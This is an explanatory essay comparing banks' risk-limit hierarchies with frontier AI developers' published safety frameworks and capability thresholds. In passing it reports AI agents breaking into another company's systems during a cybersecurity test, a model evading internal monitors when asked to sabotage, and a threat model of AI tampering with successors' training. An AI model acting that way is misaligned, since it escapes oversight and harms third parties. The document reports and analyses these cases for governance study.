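# Bank Limit Hierarchies and Operational Limits for Frontier AI Developers

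## How a bank turns risk appetite into limits, and what an AI developer would have to limit

A bank makes money by taking risks, such as lending to people who may not repay and holding securities whose prices may fall. To keep those risks within what the bank can survive, its board of directors decides how much risk to take in total, and its managers divide that total into limits for divisions, for the trading desks inside each division, and for individual traders. These nested limits are called a limit hierarchy. A government bond trader, for example, may hold bonds only up to a set amount without someone else's approval.

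Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also take risks on purpose. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train systems whose abilities they cannot fully predict, use them internally, and sell the public access to them. A model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, or act against its developer's intentions. Several developers have published policies on when such dangers require stronger safeguards. Judging whether those policies work like a bank's limits, and at which levels of the company, requires knowing what a bank's limits consist of.

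### Appetite, capacity, profile and limits

The usual terms come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), which the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, wrote to give banks and their supervisors a common language. *Risk capacity* is the most risk a bank could take on with its current resources before it ran short of capital or liquidity, outgrew its systems and expertise, or failed in its obligations to depositors, customers and others. (Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Liquidity is the bank's cash and the assets it can quickly turn into cash.) *Risk appetite* is the total amount and the kinds of risk the bank is willing to take, within that capacity, to reach its aims. *Risk limits* are the quantitative measures that divide the appetite among business lines, subsidiaries, kinds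 of risk and concentrations. The *risk profile* is an estimate of how much risk the bank is running at a given moment.

Risk capacity is something like a fact about the bank, while risk appetite is a choice its board makes. People easily confuse the two, but the difference matters a lot for AI companies because a company can announce an appetite without any measure of its capacity.

The Financial Stability Board says a useful limit must be measurable and regularly checked. It should fit the bank's actual positions, account for future conditions as well as past ones, and not be simply copied from other banks or the regulatory minimum. A bank should also have few enough limits that people can keep track of them. For risks with no natural unit, such as damage to reputation, the Board accepts a qualitative assessment instead of a number. Many of the harms that people fear from AI also lack a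 natural unit.

The most demanding condition is that a bank should express its appetite partly in measures of loss that it can divide among its business lines and then aggregate to compare with the total. Without such measures, a desk's limit has no clear connection to the board's statement.

The chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer develop the risk appetite statement, the board approves it, and the same three officers translate it into limits for the business lines. The heads of those lines monitor their own limits and must promptly report breaches. The chief risk officer monitors the limits independently and alerts the board and chief executive when a material breach could push the whole firm past its risk appetite. Internal auditors check whether people identify and report breaches. At some institutions, senior management approves the statement and the board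 only "notes" it. Boards that approve the statement themselves tend to understand it better, according to the Financial Stability Board, which advises supervisors to check board minutes for signs that the board approved it without scrutiny.

The limits can still change. When a business line sees an opportunity, the bank can raise that line's limit without raising the firm's risk appetite, either by cutting risk in another line or by transferring an unused part of another line's limit. It can also raise its capacity, for instance with new capital.

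### From the business line to the trader

The 2013 principles contain little about anything below the business line. For a US bank, the next steps come from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It issued its "heightened standards" guidelines (Appendix D to Part 30 of Title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations) in 2014. Under these guidelines, the board or its risk committee approves a written framework that includes delegations of authority from the board to committees and executives, and limits for the bank's material activities.

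Many of the limits apply to *front line units*, the parts of a bank that bring in revenue, cut costs, or provide operational support or technology. Trading divisions and IT departments are both examples. Each unit sets its own written limits for the risks relevant to it. Independent risk management, a separate group whose head has unrestricted access to the board, sets *concentration limits*, which cap how much risk may build up in one place. The combined risks of all units should stay within the limits in the board's appetite statement.

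Some risks can't be divided neatly among a bank's units, and the OCC allows for this in a footnote. Where possible, a bank should set firm-wide limits that it can split and apply to each unit. Where that is impossible, it should set limits that reasonably reflect the total risk its board and executives are willing to accept. A bank can therefore have a legitimate limit that applies only to the firm as a whole. This may be the most useful passage in the guidelines for AI developers, because their worst risks may not be divisible at all.

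The guidelines are more detailed on breaches. Front line units and risk managers should identify each breach and grade it by its effect on the bank. They should follow a set protocol for telling the board, the unit's managers, the auditors and the OCC, and should describe in writing how they have resolved the breach or will resolve it. Those responsible should face consequences that take into account how large the breach was and whether it keeps happening. Units should report on their compliance at least quarterly, and their pay should reflect the problems that risk managers and auditors have found. The limits in the appetite statement should prompt the bank to reduce risk before its earnings, capital or liquidity are in jeopardy.

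The guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in average total assets, to smaller banks whose parent company controls a bank of that size, and to any other bank that the agency judges highly complex or unusually risky. A proposal in the Federal Register (2025) would raise the threshold to $700 billion. The agency argues that the guidelines' "extreme prescriptiveness" makes sense, if anywhere, only at the largest and most complex banks. The change would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight, according to the law firm Orrick's *OCC moves to raise asset threshold for heightened oversight* (2026). The agency also asked for comments on wider revisions. As of December 2, its list of bulletins (OCC, 2026) showed a final version of its related guidelines on recovery planning, from March 2026, but no final version of this proposal, so the $50 billion threshold appears to stand.

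Two further sets of rules apply to individual trading desks. The Volcker rule bars US banks from most trading for their own profit, with exceptions for underwriting (selling a new issue of securities on behalf of the issuer) and market making (standing ready to buy from customers and sell to them). Under the eCFR's *Permitted underwriting and market making-related activities*, a bank with large trading operations that relies on these exceptions must set limits for each trading desk. The Basel Committee's *Definition of trading desk*, part of the international standards for bank capital, also covers individual traders. It requires each desk to have a head trader, or two with clearly separate roles. The desk must also have a documented strategy, limits that senior management reviews at least once a year, and "well defined trader mandates", which are the lowest level of the limit hierarchy.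 The bank must have reports ready for its supervisor that show the desk's exposures for each day, any breaches and how staff responded.

### Four families of limit

Portfolio loss limits cap what a set of positions may lose. The best-known measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a set period with a stated probability. If a bank has a one-day 99% VaR of $100 million, it expects to lose less than $100 million on 99 trading days out of 100. VaR doesn't measure how much more the bank could lose on the remaining day. Banks therefore add stress limits, which cap the loss in a particular scenario, such as a repeat of 2008 or a sudden jump in interest rates. Lower in the hierarchy, traders need limits they can check before each trade. These limits often cap a position's sensitivity, which is how much it loses when a price or an interest rate moves by one unit.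 The Basel Committee also accepts caps on the face value of what a desk holds.

Concentration and counterparty limits cap how much money the bank can have at stake with any one borrower or trading partner, or in any one industry, country, product or type of collateral. Limits on separate units can miss these concentrations, because two divisions may each be well inside their own limits while lending to the same property company. The basic measure, the money at stake, is additive, so if one division has lent the company $20 million and the other $30 million, the bank has lent it $50 million. Collateral and offsetting debts complicate the sum, but anyone in the bank can understand it.

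A third family of limits lists what a desk may trade, such as Brazilian interest-rate swaps, without setting any amounts. The Basel Committee expects each desk's strategy to include a list of permissible instruments, and the Volcker rule requires a bank to identify the instruments in which each desk makes a market and the products it may use to offset its risks. The bank needs an approval process for products that are not yet on any list, and under the heightened standards that process should take the appetite statement and the limits into account. These lists are crude, but they have one great advantage over VaR, because a bank can use them to forbid a product whose risk it doesn't know how to measure.

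The last family of limits, called delegated authority, restricts what each person may approve. A loan officer may approve loans up to a certain amount, a manager may approve larger ones, and anything above that goes to a committee. On a trading desk, delegated authority governs exceptions to limits. The Volcker rule, as published in the eCFR, requires a bank to have written procedures for reviewing and approving any trade that would take a desk over its limit. It also requires an analysis justifying any increase in the limit, even a temporary one, and an independent review of both the analysis and the approval.

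The same rule gives banks a reason to set suitable limits and enforce them. If a bank does this for a desk, the regulator presumes that the desk's positions serve the expected demand of customers, which is what the exceptions require. Regulators expect breaches to happen, and a breach is not in itself a violation. After a breach, the bank keeps the presumption only if it acts as promptly as possible to bring the desk back within its limits and follows its own approval procedures. It must also keep records of breaches and limit increases for the regulator to inspect.

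### An invented example

Take an invented bank, with round numbers chosen only for illustration. Its board sets a one-day 99% VaR limit of $100 million for the whole firm. The chief risk officer gives the bond division a limit of $60 million, the share division $50 million and the commodities division $30 million. Inside the bond division is a desk for government bonds, and on that desk works a trader who may lose at most $50,000 for each basis point by which interest rates move against her. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point. If rates move by 20 basis points, she loses 20 × $50,000, or about $1 million. (Only "about", since bond prices do not respond to interest rates in a perfectly straight line.)

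The firm's and division's limits are set in VaR and the trader's in dollars per basis point, so someone has to convert one into the other. Suppose the bank's risk model estimates that rates will move against the trader by more than 20 basis points on only one day in 100. Then her position of $50,000 per basis point, taken alone, has a VaR of about $1 million, which the risk managers can compare with the $60 million for her division and the $100 million for the firm. The trader doesn't have to calculate VaR herself, because she only needs to know her $50,000 and how much each bond adds to it.

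The divisional limits sum to $140 million, more than the firm's limit of $100 million, because the three divisions rarely lose money at the same time. If they had to sum to $100 million, the bank would leave much of its risk appetite unused on most days. But because VaR is not additive, all three divisions can stay within their limits on a day when the firm exceeds its own. The bank therefore has to measure the firm's total every day rather than infer it from divisional compliance.

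Now suppose a pension fund offers the trader a large block of bonds, and buying it would take her to $65,000 per basis point. She asks the head of the desk for a higher limit. The head can approve one until Friday if the bank has delegated that power and the desk as a whole has room under its own limit. The head writes down the reason, and a risk manager from outside the desk reviews the decision. If the trader buys before asking, the next limit report shows a breach. She has to sell down to her limit, and the breach may count against her when the bank sets her bonus.

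A division can exceed its limit through no fault of its own. Suppose markets turn nervous, and the model's estimate of the market move on a one-in-100 day rises from 20 basis points to 30. The VaR of a trader's unchanged position rises from $1 million to $1.5 million. If the same happens across the bond division, its VaR rises from $45 million to $67.5 million, which is over its limit even though it has made no trades. The division can sell bonds or ask for a higher limit. A bank can always end a breach by raising the limit, as JPMorgan did temporarily in the months before its 2012 trading losses.

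### Five questions for an AI counterpart

The example of the hypothetical trader also provides five questions for testing anything at an AI company that looks like a limit. All five have answers in the trader's case.

1. What is measured? The loss on her position for each basis point.
2. What is the ceiling? $50,000.
3. Who may approve an excess? The head of the desk, up to a point, with a review from outside the desk.
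4. What follows a breach? An entry in the next limit report, a prompt reduction, and consequences for her if she caused it.
5. Does the limit roll up to the level above? Yes, by way of the VaR model.

A real limit can fail the fifth test. Exposures to one borrower roll up by simple addition and VaR rolls up only through a model, while a list of permitted products doesn't roll up at all. Banks still treat the list as a limit, and the OCC's footnote allows for ceilings that exist at only one level. Failing the third or fourth test is more serious. If nobody in particular may approve an excess, then in practice either anybody may or nobody may, and those are very different limits. If nothing follows a breach, the ceiling predicts how much risk the company will take but doesn't restrict it. A company might also pass some tests and fail others, for example by having a precise ceiling but no procedure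 for crossing it, or an elaborate approval process with no measured quantity behind it.

### What an AI developer decides

An AI developer takes on risk at four main points.

The first is training, when the company commits computing power and data to producing a new model. Unlike a trader, who knows what she is buying, a developer learns what it has made largely by testing the model during and after training. It could limit the amount of computation, which is easy to count and add up but only loosely related to danger. Or it could limit the dangerous abilities a model may have before the company must stop or add safeguards. Those abilities are much more closely related to danger, but much harder to measure.

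Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before its public release. Staff use it to write code and run experiments, and it may work for long stretches as an agent, without a person directing each step. A developer could limit how many copies run at once, how long they work unattended, and which computers, data and accounts they can access.

A developer that releases a model as an online service can monitor how people use it and can withdraw it. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers a computer needs to run the model, anyone can copy them and the developer cannot recall them. A trader who regrets a purchase can usually sell at some price, but a developer has no similar way to undo the publication of weights.

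At release and afterwards, the company decides which users get access to which models or functions, on what conditions, and how much they can use them.

Some of these decisions resemble particular families of bank limit. Approving a release is similar to approving a new product, since both are mainly yes-or-no decisions. Conditions on access resemble counterparty limits because they depend on who the other party is. An agent's permissions inside the company resemble delegated authority, except that the delegate is software. These are analogies, and none of the bank rules above deals with AI developers. The first family, the cap on portfolio loss, has no obvious equivalent among these decisions, although in a bank it links the board's risk appetite to the trader's mandate.

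An AI developer that wanted to start from capacity, as a bank does, would have to decide whose capacity to bear loss should set the scale before it wrote its first limit. The Financial Stability Board defines capacity mainly by the institution's own resources. A bank that exceeds its capacity fails, and although depositors and taxpayers may suffer too, the owners lose their money first. An AI developer with plenty of cash might survive an event that killed many people who had never heard of it, so on a narrow reading of the definition its capacity would be large. The definition does mention obligations to customers and "other stakeholders", which a board could use to justify a broader reading, but it doesn't specify how much harm to strangers would exceed the institution's capacity.

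### Earlier proposals to borrow from finance

AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that AI developers have been reinventing risk management in isolation, sometimes under new names. It draws on finance because financial risks are also varied and fast-moving, since an institution can lose millions on a trading floor in seconds. According to the commentary, each type of risk in a financial institution has a single owner who keeps up with new threats, and the owners meet regularly as a committee. It recommends that AI developers likewise name an owner for each area, such as malware or national security, and have the owners meet.

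That suggestion is sensible, and it bears on the third of the five questions, since a named owner is at least a candidate for approving an excess. But AI Frontiers proposes no limits for these owners to enforce. It also doesn't use finance as the model for every risk. It points out that if a terrorist uses an AI system to develop a bioweapon, the harm falls on society and not on the developer, which is the same gap found in the definition of capacity. For risks of that kind, its model is environmental risk assessment.

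*Strategies for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Conti-Brown, Werbach and Coglianese, 2025) is part of a series that combines insights from AI and financial regulation. It starts from how much AI tools differ in their uses and in the harms that may follow, and treats this variety as the fundamental difficulty for regulators. The same variety makes a limit hierarchy difficult to build, because a hierarchy needs at least one unit that means the same thing in every part of the company.

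In November 2026 the OCC (2026) issued a framework for examiners who review banks' own use of AI, which the agency now calls "Super Intelligence", following an executive order of that October. Banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI, and the agency avoids implying that they must add up their AI risk across the firm. AI can increase or alter the risks that a bank already tracks, such as credit risk and operational risk, and the bank should manage it as part of those risks. The agency suggests that controls become stricter as the possible consequences grow and as the bank gives AI more authority. A simple program that can initiate payments may therefore deserve more attention than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

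An AI developer can't adopt this solution as it stands. A bank can cover AI risk under its existing limits, which are backed by capital, but a developer has no such limits. The rule of thumb about consequences and authority is easier to adopt because it needs no common unit or total, and a developer could apply it to its own agents immediately.

Neither the owners and committees in AI Frontiers nor the examiners' framework reaches the level of a desk at an AI developer, and it is not obvious what a desk would be there. The Basel Committee defines a desk as an unambiguous group of traders or trading accounts with a defined scope of risk, and each account belongs to only one desk, so a bank can say whose position has gone over its limit. A research or product team at an AI company resembles a desk in having a head and a budget, but many teams, and perhaps millions of customers, use the same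 model at the same time. If the model turns out to be dangerous, the danger is present wherever the model runs, and a limit on one team's use of it may constrain very little.

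## Published safety frameworks: capability thresholds compared with bank limits

A developer that can't identify an equivalent of a trading desk can attach its limits to the model instead, as the published safety frameworks do. Each framework lists a few dangerous abilities, describes a level of each, and sets out what the company should do when a model reaches that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' frameworks, defines these capability thresholds as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Under that definition, a model may pass a threshold if the developer adds safeguards, whereas a trader who exceeds a limit has to come back under it.

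### The thresholds in force

Anthropic's framework reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Google DeepMind's reached version 3.1 in April 2026. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but was still applying the 2025 thresholds when it released a new model in September.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Another threshold concerns new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. For these, Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, and asks whether the model could replace a world-leading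 specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of perhaps hundreds.

The threshold for misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions, depends on both a system's ability and how much the company has entrusted to it. A system crosses the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough of independent action and subterfuge that it could plausibly commit sabotage with grave and irreversible consequences. Anthropic expects this to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors. This threshold is the closest of the four to a limit on a position, because the same model might cross it with wide access but not with narrow access.

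The fourth threshold, for automated research, is the only one with a numerical test, and Anthropic currently applies it only to AI research. A model can cross it by being able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. It can also cross it through a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which means at least double the normal rate.

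Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better algorithms make each unit of it three times as productive. Together these gains give a ninefold improvement, and two such years give 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling the rate therefore means an 81-fold improvement in one year, rather than 18-fold. Anthropic also requires that the new pace be double the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of the change, and the trend must point to further acceleration.

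In Version 3.4, Anthropic decided that progress would not count as dramatically accelerated if AI tools made research dramatically faster than it would be without them but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The test depends partly on the overall pace of AI development, so two equally capable models could fall on different sides of it, depending on what else was happening in the field.

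OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to the right equipment, it could make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

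One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement can be compared with Anthropic's doubling. A model meets the test if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. On the ninefold baseline above, progress at five times the normal pace would mean an improvement of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, in a year. The companies measure from different baselines, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, their thresholds for the same danger are far apart, and neither company has said what level of risk its threshold represents.

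Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains most clearly where such a line comes from. The company traces the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, and sets each Critical Capability Level at the smallest set of abilities that a model would need. There are critical levels for four areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
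- harmful manipulation
- AI research

In April 2026 the company added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas for risks that are significant but not severe.

Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before a critical level. If experts find that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is still acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. A bank might similarly move an early-warning threshold without changing the limit itself.

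### The five questions put to a threshold

The companies measure the ability of their AI systems, which they infer from tests and expert judgement. Ability indicates harm only indirectly, much as the size of a bond position indicates only indirectly the loss on it. A bank, however, has a model that converts position size into loss.

Safety frameworks usually define capability thresholds with phrases such as "significantly help" and "meaningful counterfactual assistance", so two competent assessors could disagree about whether the same test results cross a threshold. The thresholds for automated research are more precise, although Anthropic's repeated revisions suggest that numerical thresholds still require judgement.

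Each company has people who decide whether the safeguards are good enough for a model above a capability threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision. The question of who may approve an excess hardly arises, because a model above a threshold isn't in breach of anything.

Capability thresholds differ most from trading limits on the fourth question, what follows a breach. The invented trader has to sell when she goes over $50,000 per basis point, but when a model goes over a capability threshold, the developer builds protections around it and the model normally keeps the ability. For the first threshold, for example, Anthropic plans to maintain at least its existing protections, which include automated filters on the model's inputs and outputs, exemptions for trusted users, and controls against theft of the weights.

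Capability thresholds also do not combine into a company-wide limit. Each applies to one model and one kind of danger at a time, and they have no common unit. Google DeepMind considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model has reached none of the company's capability levels. Under that rule, ten models just below a threshold count the same as one, and a model with a billion users counts the same as one with a thousand.

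Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that analyses the risk remaining after safeguards for each threat model and then attempts an overall assessment. In the Financial Stability Board's terms, this is a risk profile, which a bank would compare with the risk appetite its board had already set. Anthropic has no such figure, so it explains in each report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. That argument may be sound, but Anthropic makes it after the risk is known, without having decided in advance what risk would be too high.

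### A trigger for safeguards, with a conditional stop

Capability thresholds are comparable to a bank's approval of a new product, which lets traders use the product once the responsible staff are satisfied with the controls. Approval doesn't cap how much the bank may lose on the product, so the bank needs a separate limit for that.

OpenAI's Critical level is the hardest case for this reading because it sounds like a ceiling. OpenAI's own rule is to "halt further development" at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company first had to apply the rule in the summer of 2026, to a model called Astra.

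On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet its new, stricter security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

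The large run restarted on August 28. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. The release came two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, and was accompanied by OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did and led it to spend time and money. How much of the delay it caused is less clear, because OpenAI slowed down partly in response to a separate incident, in which its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. The process changed the controls but did not make Astra less capable, and OpenAI released the model while it was still above the threshold. A bank follows the same steps when it approves a dangerous product after improving its controls.

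Safeguards resemble a hedge in some respects. If a desk over its VaR limit buys protection against a fall in prices, its VaR drops back within the limit, although it still holds every bond. OpenAI may have done the equivalent by keeping a dangerous ability and adding safeguards, and the comparison explains why a developer might reasonably do so. But the bank reruns its model with the hedge included and compares the new VaR with the limit. OpenAI reported test results for its safeguards and concluded that they sufficed, without saying how likely severe harm remained or what likelihood would lead the company to refuse to release.

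The other two frameworks fit the product-approval reading more easily. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical levels for misuse, the company must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level before deploying the model externally. It doesn't have to do so before deploying the model internally or developing it further, but it must still secure the model's weights. For the critical levels in AI research, the requirement also covers high-risk internal deployment.

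Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and doesn't commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. It adopted this division in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one careful developer could leave the field to less careful ones. It promises delays in two situations, both involving models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Outside these situations it "would strongly consider pausing". A trading limit that applied only when a bank was well ahead of its rivals, or when all of them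 had limits too, would be strange, though defensible if the main danger came from the market as a whole.

Google DeepMind also considers competitors when judging what is acceptable. If other public models are as capable as its own and have few safeguards, it reasons that releasing its model probably adds little risk. It may also treat its security as adequate because it matches the security of similar models. The Financial Stability Board warns banks against copying other banks' limits, and AI developers face a similar danger. If each developer measures itself against the rest, they can all become less careful without breaking their own rules.

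### Starting from the risk

A capability threshold would be more like a bank limit if the developer first decided how much risk to accept and then worked out what level of capability would produce that much risk. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold states directly how much risk is too much. For example, an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They considered risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions. The invented bank did something similar when it converted a VaR figure into dollars per basis point,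 so that the trader had a number she could check.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a full procedure. The developer first sets a risk tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per unit of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, the developer can instead set a probability for a described event, such as "no more than a 10% chance per year that an AI model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure".

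It then translates the tolerance into pairs of measurable indicators. A key risk indicator is a proxy for the level of danger, usually a score on a test of some ability. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the safeguards work, such as how often users get around them. If the risk indicator reaches a certain level, the paired control indicator must reach a certain level too. If the developer can't meet that control level, it must pause development until it can.

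The tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator depend on each other, so fixing any two determines the third. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, the developer must maintain security level 3, on a scale of how well it protects the model from theft, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. (The printed version has damages "below $500M", presumably a slip.)

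They don't show how the three numbers connect, but an example with more invented figures can. Suppose experts put the chance that a competent criminal group tries to steal the model in a given year at 50%. An attempt succeeds 20% of the time at security level 2 and 4% of the time at level 3. A group that has stolen a model scoring 60% has a 25% chance of using it to cause $500 million in damage. At level 2, the yearly chance of that damage is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2.5%, which exceeds the 1% tolerance. At level 3, it is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.25, or 0.5%, which is within the tolerance.

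The next model scores 75%, and the experts raise the last figure from 25% to 60%. At level 3 the risk is 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.6, or 1.2%. To bring it below roughly 1%, the developer has to improve its security until fewer than about 3.3% of attempts succeed (0.5 × 0.033 × 0.6). If it can't, it is not allowed to proceed with a model that scores 75%.

At that point the capability threshold has become a real limit. Campos and colleagues note that developers have few safeguards against the gravest risks, so the strength of those safeguards is often fixed and developers can mainly vary capability. If the risk tolerance is also fixed, a company that can't improve its safeguards can only hold back the model. Published frameworks work as triggers mainly because they don't fix the tolerance, so a company can conclude that whatever safeguards it has built are enough.

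The procedure also comes close to supplying the top of a limit hierarchy. Campos and colleagues describe the tolerance as a budget of risk that a developer may divide among abilities, giving more to cyber risk, say, if it wants its model to be good at coding. The resemblance to a bank's board dividing its appetite among divisions is strong, although their own models are mostly aviation and nuclear power. (Whether one can add such portions of risk back together is a separate problem.)

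They also address whose capacity for loss should set the scale, arguing that regulators should, in principle, set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes because it represents what society will accept. Their example is the US Federal Aviation Administration, which allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flying.

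The procedure is weak in the middle, where it relies on expert estimates. If the true chance of damage in the example were 50% instead of 25%, the first model at level 3 would be exactly at the 1% limit instead of comfortably below it. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that it is still difficult to link capabilities to risks in this way. A bank can check its VaR against the next day's losses, but the experts in the example would have to wait years for a single relevant event.

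### How the companies' frameworks scored

The same research group, SaferAI, has measured how far the companies are from this scheme. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria derived from Campos and colleagues. The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. On each criterion, a company could score from 0% for no mention to 100% for meeting the highest standard. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more checked the results for consistency.

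Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best existing practice for each criterion would have scored 54%. This hypothetical score was lowest, at 39%, for analysis and evaluation, the group that covers risk tolerance and the paired indicators.

On defining a risk tolerance, Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for instance, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. A risk limit needs both. If a bank told its traders only that it considers a $1 billion loss severe, they wouldn't know how much they could buy.

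Companies scored somewhat better on indicators described in words than on numerical ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% for describing thresholds of dangerous capability, but eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for quantifying them. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 10% for numerical thresholds on safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users may get around them. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 50%, for justifying its pairs of indicators, because it had tied levels of security to levels of capability and given reasons.

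OpenAI's results for Astra show why control indicators need required levels. On September 1, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Two days later, it reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain acts of sabotage. Both results would make reasonable control indicators. The first had improved and the second had got worse, but without a required level for either, a reader can't tell whether the combination was good enough.

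The ratings need some caution. Stelling and colleagues looked only at the frameworks, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly, and they gave credit for having a process without judging its quality. They also used their own group's scheme as the standard, and they disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. But the most important finding, that none of the twelve frameworks gives a probability of harm the company will accept, doesn't depend on the scoring, and readers can check it against the frameworks themselves.

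Some of the scores are also out of date. Anthropic's are for version 2.2 of its policy. They include 50% for a commitment to pause training if safeguards fell short, which the company has since replaced with the narrower promises described above. Google DeepMind lost marks for having only one level of threshold in most areas and no criteria for accepting the risk of misalignment. It has since added the tracked levels and a rule for models that reach the tracked level for AI research and misalignment. That rule still depends on the company's assessment that it has brought the risk "to an acceptable level".

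### What the law adds, and what remains unsettled

European rules now call for something closer to a limit. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must define risk tiers for each of the main systemic risks, the large-scale dangers that the most capable models pose. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though they may also use other measures, such as risk estimates. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable. It may go ahead only if they are.

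The requirement to judge overall risk goes further than most of the companies' own thresholds. But the Code lets each developer decide what is acceptable, so a company could comply with tiers that work exactly like today's thresholds. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the Code and California law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

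California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains unclear what would count as a violation. Violations are harder to prove when a framework is vague, so a developer that adopted a numerical tolerance would expose itself to fines that a developer promising "acceptable" risk could probably avoid. This is the opposite of the incentive one would want. The Volcker rule, by contrast, rewards a bank for setting suitable limits and enforcing them.

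*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to think that developers need to do more than choose a number. In established standards, during planning and before analysing any particular risk, an organisation decides how much risk is acceptable. It later judges each risk against those criteria. The paper finds open problems at both stages. It also sorts open problems into three types: those on which science has reached no consensus, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but haven't done it.

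The missing tolerances seem to have three causes. The first is scientific, because nobody knows how to estimate the probabilities well. The second is that developers judge whether a risk is acceptable after testing the model, relative to competitors and benefits, which conflicts with the usual order of work. The third is partly a failure to act, since a company could state a tolerance tomorrow and admit that it can't yet measure itself against it. Developers also need to identify scenarios before they can estimate their probabilities, but according to Ziosi and colleagues, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

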